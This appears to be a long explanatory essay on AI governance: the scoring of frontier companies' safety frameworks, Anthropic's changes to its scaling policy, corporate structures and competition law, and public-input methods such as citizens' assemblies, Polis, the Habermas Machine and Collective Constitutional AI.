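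OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces, since these reports also advertise the product. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files someone would have to steal to copy a model.

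This is roughly the expected pattern, but a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't measure how much the companies would have done anyway.

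At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a stronger promise. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Sixteen companies signed at the time and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR. Each also promised to publish a safety framework, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 had not done so by November 2025.

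*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking their own rules. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%. Each of those practices is already in some company's framework, so most companies could probably promise more than they do.

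These grades measure what companies wrote. Outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks, so *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposed independent reviews. Only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews by then. In July 2026, Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that another outside review had found the leading companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols.

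California has since introduced a penalty for breaking these promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. OpenAI currently takes in that much revenue in about 13 minutes. Such a fine would outweigh the gain from releasing an important model early only if the company expected a great many violations or also worried about its reputation.

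The newest American promises are again voluntary. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. But it now has deadlines, which make it easier to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

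### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and its history is the best-documented case of a company making a costly promise while competing. The September 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

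The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

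On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

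Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risks were low, but could not show that they were high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. No single company could provide some of the safeguards that the most capable models might need, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers. Another problem, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company that must pause at a threshold has a reason not to notice that it has reached it.

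To comply with the old policy, Anthropic developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were affordable, but withdrew it before reaching the levels at which it expected them to become very expensive.

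Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when the two-company game predicts rushing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

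In the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise the company would not have kept. They valued the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, which also cover some models the company uses only internally. They still thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, and that, given its argument, it should lobby harder for regulation. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

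In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research.

The harshest criticism of Anthropic came on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It ends by calling on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI development to go faster. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and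 Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures six days later. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's weakened scaling policy, and *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The signatories' complaint that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained at length. Their main charge is harder to answer. A company can sincerely fear a race and still join it, because each player in the game does better by rushing. But every competitor can use this defence, and outsiders cannot tell a company that races reluctantly from one that uses its reluctance as advertising.

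Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down after all. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explained, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it went ahead. No incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race.

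Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect on the risks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that their model gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which they think is a slight underestimate. The delay is short because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Amodei had also announced a trial in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. If Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects full automation of that research to arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay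 superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers can keep using a previous model that is only slightly worse.

The delay shows that Anthropic had more room to slow down than its February argument might suggest. It slowed a training run alone, without a promise from any rival, in the month of its stock-market listing. But it chose the length of the delay itself and could have ended it at any time. It also kept its researchers working, which limited how far the delay set it back. A year-long delay would show much more about how much room the company has, as would evidence in 2027 about whether customers had left in the meantime.

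### Can a company's structure protect a goal?

AI companies face pressure from investors as well as rivals. Investors may object to a costly goal, but Anthropic and OpenAI both have company structures that limit what investors can do about it.

Both are public benefit corporations under the law of Delaware, where many American companies register. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders. Those of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This protects directors legally if they forgo profit, but it rarely forces them to. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a user harmed by a chatbot cannot sue on this ground. The shareholders need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

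Anthropic has added stronger protection. Under the structure Fortune described in October 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven founders control, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November therefore cannot vote out its leaders for delaying a model.

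Shareholders can still sell their shares, and Anthropic may need to raise more money to meet its computing commitments. The structure also does not bind rivals, whom the company blamed for the end of its pause commitment. The Trust has only a limited role in such decisions, because the board approves changes to the scaling policy "in consultation with" it. Williams and Freund note an exception when the case for going ahead with a model rests partly on how little risk it adds to what already exists. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the risk report.

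A structure of this kind protects whatever goals its controllers hold. Nobody outside the company elects the founders or the trustees, so the founders could use it either to preserve a goal that the public had agreed on or to ignore one. It helped in early 2026 that Anthropic's leaders were willing to defy the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, but another company's leaders could have used the same freedom to agree to its demands.

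OpenAI's history shows how legal control can fail in practice. A nonprofit founded in 2015 controlled the company, and in November 2023 its board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board could not run the company without employees or capital, and Altman returned within five days.

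When OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained conditions in return for not opposing the change. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the new company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can require safeguards and stop a model's release. The company must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance. These conditions are stricter than the general law on public benefit corporations, and public officials can enforce them.

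Advertising was an early test of these commitments. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort" at a Harvard event in May 2024. OpenAI announced its first ads less than three months after its reorganisation. Abiri takes this as evidence that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient.

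OpenAI changed course, but it did not break a promise, because Altman had called ads a last resort and had not ruled them out. The conditions did not rule them out either. They put safety and security above profit, and an ad under an answer does not obviously threaten either, even if it could later give the company a reason to encourage dependence. OpenAI could also present ads as part of its mission, because they pay for free access. The Foundation, which received about a quarter of the company's shares, also benefits from the revenue.

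OpenAI's need for the money is hard to judge. Ads still bring in less than a tenth of its revenue, so it could probably have done without them in 2026. The far larger sums it expects from them by 2030 would be harder to replace. A rule against advertising would have cost OpenAI little at first and more every year, but its structure contained no such rule. To protect users from dependence, the attorneys general would have had to write that goal into the conditions.

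### When rivals may agree

Both companies in the two-company game would gain from a binding agreement to be careful. Competition law limits which agreements companies can make, because customers usually lose when rivals stop competing. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by their effect on competition.

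An agreement to limit competition can be illegal even when the parties mean well. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that only Congress could decide that competition itself was harmful. A joint promise by AI companies to delay all new models by six weeks could face the same objection, because it would restrict output on the grounds that competition is dangerous.

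An agreement on common safety tests is easier to defend because it helps customers compare products and leaves companies free to compete on price, quality and release dates. American courts generally allow industry standards if the procedure for setting them is fair and does not let members shut out rivals. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds all of them. A company that decides by itself to match its competitors' precautions, as Anthropic's policy now provides, is not making an agreement.

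European Union law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers with most of the European market set a minimum efficiency standard by agreeing to stop selling their least efficient machines, partly because buyers would save on electricity. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler that capped quality, under which they would not clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

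By this logic, AI companies could probably agree not to release a model without certain tests. An agreed limit on a model's capabilities would be riskier, because it looks like the car makers' deal even if its purpose is to protect the public. The companies would have to persuade the authorities that customers are better off with a less capable product.

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the American regulator of stockbrokers. That regulator is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers to join it, and a government agency supervises its rules. Brokers who follow the rules therefore do not lose customers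 to brokers who stay outside it. A voluntary AI body could set common tests, but it could not stop a company from leaving when the tests became expensive.

Governments can also permit cooperation that competition law would otherwise discourage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate under official supervision and to give them a legal defence against competition claims. A similar arrangement could let AI companies plan a joint delay, although it would not bind competitors abroad.

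## Who could set the goals, and can people agree on them?

Even if the law let AI companies bind each other to a goal, someone would still have to choose it. At least six kinds of decision-maker could, each with a different claim to speak for others.

| Who decides | Source of authority | Whom it leaves out | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | They own and control the model | Almost everyone the model affects | Any design detail, at once |
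| Experts | Knowledge of the subject | People with experience but no credentials | Which tests reveal a danger, and how large it is |
| Legislatures | Election | Foreigners, children, future generations | Binding rules, taxes and bans within their territory |
| Intergovernmental bodies | Consent of member governments | Opposition parties, and people whose governments do not represent them | Broad principles, and treaties for states that ratify them |
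| Users, through feedback | Experience of the product | Non-users, and people affected by someone else's use | Mostly the tone and content of answers |
| Panels drawn by lot | Resemblance to the public, and time to deliberate | People who decline or cannot attend | Recommendations on whatever question the convener asks |

AI companies can change their models quickly, but the people affected did not choose those companies. A panel drawn by lot resembles the public much more closely than a company does, but it usually has no power to enforce its advice. Some of the best results have come from combining several of these groups. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States replaced its formula for allocating donated kidneys, which critics feared discriminated against older people and ignored urgent need. After many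 rounds of public consultation, experts, patients and advocates settled on a ten-factor formula that doctors and patient groups praised. The process took 20 years, while AI companies now replace their main models within months.

Experts can estimate how often a chatbot overlooks signs that a user is suicidal, but their training does not equip them to decide whether one miss in a thousand is acceptable in a service that comforts many other people. The same is true of the committees that write technical standards.

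Users already influence goals, because companies train models on their ratings. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging these ratings hides the preferences of minorities. Suppose 80% of users rate a blunt style at +1, and the other 20% find it so hurtful that they rate it at −3. The average is still +0.2, so training favours bluntness. Developers also often discard examples on which raters disagree, which removes cases where people's values conflict. Bao and colleagues cite research that found that ChatGPT's cultural profile matched no real population.

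### Decisions a public could make

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies decisions that a group could make during the development of an AI system. It matches these to problems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. The table applies this framework to an imaginary tutoring system for schools.

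| Stage | Question for the tutoring system | A way to combine preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Should schools use it at all, and what must it achieve first? | Vote for a set of measures, then take the median of the proposed thresholds |
| Data | What mix of textbooks, websites and pupils' work should it learn from? | Each group proposes shares, and a rule combines them |
| Labelling | Which sample answers are good teaching? | Raters vote, or the developer keeps the whole spread of opinion |
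| Model design and training objectives | How much accuracy is worth giving up for lower energy use? | Vote among workable designs, or let groups veto some |
| Alignment | Which principles should guide its answers? | Elect a set of principles, much as voters elect a committee |
| Release | Did it meet the thresholds? | Hold another vote if the results are unclear |
| Use | Which sources may it consult, and which principle wins in a conflict? | Vote on general rules, since nobody can vote on every answer |

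The choice of method matters because a group gains much less by overstating its position when answers are combined with a median than with an average. Suppose five groups state the highest error rate they would tolerate in the tutoring system, and their answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The average is 6.2% and the median is 3%. If the last group exaggerates and says 50%, the average almost doubles to 12.2%, but the median stays at 3%.

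Bachmann and colleagues also propose ways to test whether a system responds to what people asked for. Comparing the system's answers with and without the public's input is a better test than checking for equal treatment, which a company could pass by ignoring everybody. If everyone prefers the answers given without their input, the consultation made things worse.

The framework doesn't specify who counts as a stakeholder or how to make a company hand over any of these decisions. Developers can also dismiss public preferences about model design by saying their own choices are technically necessary. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the public could instead rule out designs with unacceptable effects and leave engineers to choose among the rest.

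### Citizens' assemblies

Few people have thought much about training data, so a quick vote would mostly record guesses. A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to learn before it decides. A convener, usually a government, sets the question, and organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households. They select members, often about 100, from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members meet over several weekends to question experts and advocates, and discuss the testimony in small groups with trained facilitators. They then draft recommendations, vote on them and send a report to the convener.

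Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of its members favoured allowing abortion for any reason. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban in 2018. The assembly only had to make a recommendation, because elected politicians and voters made the decision.

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. An assembly sacrifices mass participation, and its equality is imperfect because most people decline the invitation and those who accept may be unusually interested in the subject, even if they match the population in age and region. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that research on whether assemblies lead to better decisions has been mixed.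 The convener's choice of question also limits what an assembly can achieve. If a company asks only how its chatbot should discuss politics, the members may never consider whether the chatbot should carry advertising.

### Polis

Polis, an open-source platform that became well known through its use in Taiwan, lets thousands of people take part, but without face-to-face discussion. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations. The convener starts with a set of short statements, typically 23. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They cannot reply to each other, but they can submit their own statements for others to vote on. As people vote, the software sorts them into two to five groups whose members vote alike.

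Polis uses a score called group-aware consensus to find statements that all the groups support. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, starts by estimating the chance that a random member of each group agrees with the statement:

p = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added numbers stop a few early votes from deciding the result. If three people in a group have voted and all agree, p is 0.8 instead of 1. The score is the product of the estimates for all the groups:

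score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose there are two large groups of equal size. In the first, 95% agree that a chatbot should never give medical advice, but only 40% agree in the second. The statement's score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. Another statement, that a chatbot should give medical advice but name its sources, is supported by 65% of the first group and 62% of the second, so it scores 0.65 × 0.62 = 0.40. This statement scores higher, although its average support is lower (63.5% compared with 67.5%).

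Multiplying the two groups' support penalises a statement that one group dislikes, but other formulas do so more strictly. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower of the two groups' support. That measure ranks a statement with 60% support in both groups above one with 90% and 50%, while multiplication ranks the second higher, by 0.45 to 0.36. The two measures usually gave similar results in the paper's data, but an organiser who wants to protect minorities still has to decide how much protection to give them.

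The number of groups can matter even more. For example, a statement supported by 80% of one group and 60% of a second scores 0.48, while a statement supported by 65% of both scores 0.42. If the software split the second group into equal halves, support for the first statement might be 95% in one half and 25% in the other, with support for the second statement still at 65% in each. The scores would then be 0.19 and 0.27, so the second statement would win although nobody had changed their vote.

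Gelauff recalculated the opinion groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got the same number as Polis in only 70 of them. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so its result depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation found five opinion groups, the most that Polis can report.

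The convener and the software also influence which statements people see. In conversations that kept adding new statements, conveners rejected 45% of participants' submissions, and the typical participant voted on only 15% of the available statements. The software gives priority to statements that others have liked. Other things being equal, a statement with ten "agree" votes has 121 times the priority of one with ten "disagree" votes. A programming error disabled this ranking from March 2025 to July 2026.

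These problems matter less if Polis only sets the agenda. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) reports that participants in vTaiwan, the Taiwanese consultation process, treat Polis statements as a starting point for in-person negotiations. The problems matter more when a score decides what goes into a document. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic used a cut-off score of about 0.72 to pick principles for an experimental model.

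### The Habermas Machine

A list of popular statements is not yet a policy, and some of them may conflict. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to write a single text that a whole group can support. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
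3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predictions as votes, using a counting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It shows the best drafts to the group, whose members rank them.
5. Members write criticisms of the winning draft, and the system uses these to produce revised drafts, which members rank again.
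6. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, they compared it with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator, after some training and with the promise of a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator.

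Other groups used the machine to discuss several questions. The researchers measured agreement in each group as the gap between the shares on the two sides, so an 80 to 20 split scored 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change. Minorities made up 29% of members in groups that disagreed. Their views carried 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the criticism stage gave them more influence.

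The researchers also ran a virtual assembly with 200 people who matched the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change. The assembly lasted three hours in total and had no expert testimony. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not give participants information, so a group that starts with a false belief may agree on it.

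Later experiments have tested other kinds of AI help. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups whose members held different facts shared about 2.5 more of them when an AI facilitated the discussion than when a human did. This supports using AI in group discussions but does not replicate the finding about common ground. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had no human facilitator for comparison.

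Philosophers and political theorists have objected to the aim itself. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement a machine can generate. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the machine gives people a secondary role. Its participants never speak to each other, and someone who accepts a well-written compromise may not understand the other side any better. That understanding might matter as much as the text when a company must follow a goal for years.

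The machine's developers accept that larger groups bring new difficulties. A statement that a thousand people endorse may have little substance, and nobody can easily check whether it reflects all their opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages so that people can inspect every step. If such a system helped to set goals for AI, it would also matter who ran it, because an AI company would have an interest in how the machine worded any limit on the company's products.

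### When majorities go in circles

Even with better procedures, a group's preferences may not produce a single winner. Suppose a public has to choose how a chatbot responds by default when a user describes a quarrel. The chatbot can reassure the user, ask what kind of help they want, or challenge them with the other person's point of view. Three equally large groups each rank these options differently.

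| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Reassure | Ask | Challenge |
| **Group 2** | Ask | Challenge | Reassure |
| **Group 3** | Challenge | Reassure | Ask |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer reassuring to asking, groups 1 and 2 prefer asking to challenging, and groups 2 and 3 prefer challenging to reassuring. Each option therefore loses to another by two groups to one.

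Whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner, so a company running this consultation could get any result it wanted even if everyone voted honestly. If the public first votes between reassuring and asking, reassuring wins but then loses to challenging. If the first vote is between challenging and reassuring, challenging wins but then loses to asking.

Arrow's theorem shows that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, and proved that no such rule can meet three conditions at once: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets their way.

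The second condition fails in the chatbot example. Suppose a rule breaks the circle by ranking reassuring first, and the company then withdraws asking, a losing option. A majority prefers challenging to reassuring, so if the rule follows the majority when two options remain, challenging now wins. The list of options therefore affects the result, and a fair process has to let participants add to it.

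Despite the theorem, people can still agree, and a vote can still produce a clear winner. If the options lie on a scale, such as how readily a chatbot suggests seeing a doctor, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal point, the median voter's choice beats every other option. Arrow's result concerns rankings, so it does not apply directly to Polis, which asks people to approve or reject each statement. Polis has other weaknesses. For example, its results depend on how the software groups people.

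A group can also sometimes avoid making one choice for everyone by letting each user pick a setting. This works well for the length of answers, but less well for the quarrel, because the user's choice also affects the other person.

### Agreement across countries

Many AI products have users all over the world, so agreement within one country may not be enough. The largest cross-national study of how people want machines to behave is the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018. In an online game, people from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare if it could not avoid killing someone.

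Players generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China than in one that included much of Latin America. Players in countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The players had chosen to take part and many were young men, so the results do not represent whole populations.

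In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving had already rejected one of these popular preferences, concluding that a car must not choose between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition. Its experts put equal treatment ahead of what many members of the public wanted. Wide agreement therefore does not by itself make a goal acceptable, and a public process needs limits that protect people whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice.

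Evidence on chatbots comes from smaller samples. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs Global Dialogues, a repeated survey of about a thousand people from dozens of countries. One round can show which rules have broad support in an international sample, but it includes perhaps twenty people from an average country, too few to show reliably how most countries differ.

### Vague goals and particular cases

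A sceptic could accept all these procedures and still expect people to agree only while the goals stay as vague as the OECD's "autonomy". Some supporters may withdraw their support once the goals specify, for example, whether a chatbot may message a lonely user.

Dong and colleagues tested whether vaguer statements do win broader support. They counted a statement as ambiguous if people disagreed about what it permits in particular cases. If x is the average judgment that it permits a case, from 0 to 1, the ambiguity for that case is

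4x(1 − x)

If people are evenly divided on whether "respect users' autonomy" permits the message to the lonely user, the statement's ambiguity in that case is 1, the maximum. If 5% think "never start a conversation" permits it, the ambiguity is 0.19. A statement's overall score is its average ambiguity over many cases.

Vaguer statements did not win broader support in any of four Polis conversations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. In data from the Habermas Machine, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while opposition hardly changed. People may distrust a proposal if they cannot tell what it would do.

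This evidence against the sceptic has limits. Language models simulated the people who judged the cases, and their scores matched real people's only moderately in the one area where Dong and colleagues compared them. The study also found correlations, which may have other causes. Citizens who vote online lose nothing by rejecting a vague statement, whereas diplomats may need a text that every government can sign. The sceptic may therefore be right about treaties, even if wrong about citizens' panels.

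The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people can agree on how to decide a particular case without agreeing on the deeper reasons. He calls these decisions "incompletely theorized agreements", and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies the idea to AI. For example, a religious believer, a utilitarian and a libertarian might all say that a chatbot must not claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. The believer objects to lying, the utilitarian to the harm it causes, and the libertarian to the violation of the user's choice.

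Agreement on one case may not settle the next. Suppose a panel agrees that a chatbot may not message a lonely user to restart a conversation. The developer then asks whether the chatbot may remind a patient to take medicine, or a student to practise French. The answer depends on whether the panel objected to interruption, to manipulation or to the company's profit motive. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people need underlying values to interpret a rule at all. Sunstein admits that reasoning from one case to another requires some idea of which similarities matter, but thinks that settled judgments about cases deserve more weight than general theories.

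A panel could reduce this problem by recording a narrow reason with each decision, such as "the message served the company more than the user". Under that reason, a model could send the medicine reminder but not a message meant only to bring the user back, and engineers could test a model on both. The panel might still disagree about the French reminder. Courts can resolve such disputes as they arise because they keep hearing new cases, but a citizens' assembly usually disbands after its report. A goal based on agreed cases would need a panel that meets again, or another body with the authority to extend the panel's decisions to new cases.

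## When the public was consulted, did the AI change?

A company can collect thousands of opinions and publish them without altering anything it sells. Uptake, the extent to which a consultation changed something, has four levels:

1. Results published: the organiser releases what people said.
2. Behaviour document changed: the company rewrites its published rules for its models.
3. Model trained differently: engineers use the new rules in training, and the model behaves differently.
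4. Product decision changed: the company releases, withholds or redesigns something because of what people said.

Each level needs its own evidence, because a company can edit a document without retraining a model. If a government runs the consultation, a law takes the place of the behaviour document. The fourth level is then met only if companies change their products in response.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

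In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit that runs Global Dialogues, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a list of principles, or constitution. A model produces two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic then trains the model on thousands of these choices so that it favors answers that fit the principles. Anthropic's employees had written the existing list, so the experiment tested what would happen if the public wrote it instead.

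A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because trial runs without this filter had produced off-topic statements. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the voting platform Polis. Moderators kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as for AI to report illegal activity.

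Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, the team selected the statements with the most support across both opinion groups that Polis found, until they also covered 95 ideas. It then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. This procedure dropped the questions that divided people most. For example, it excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

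Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's 75 principles alongside the company's 58. The team judged that the two lists shared about half of their concepts and values. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

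The half of the principles that differed mostly did not conflict. Some of the public's additions, such as that answers should be creative, convenient or not scary, are compatible with everything on Anthropic's list. Anthropic's list had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer cultures, which have no direct counterpart in the public's list, written by Americans. Both lists had a principle related to dependence. Anthropic's was to choose the answer "least intended to build a relationship with the user", and the public's was to choose the one that most encouraged users to consult other sources.

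### What the test model did

Anthropic trained two small models, a Public model on the new constitution and a Standard model on its own constitution. Everything else was the same, including the data, settings and number of training steps.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from people's choices between answers | 6 | 8 |
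| Harmlessness, from people's choices between answers | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 22-point gap means people would choose the Standard model's answer about 53% of the time. This difference was only just statistically significant, and Anthropic's earlier blog post, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, had reported no significant difference.

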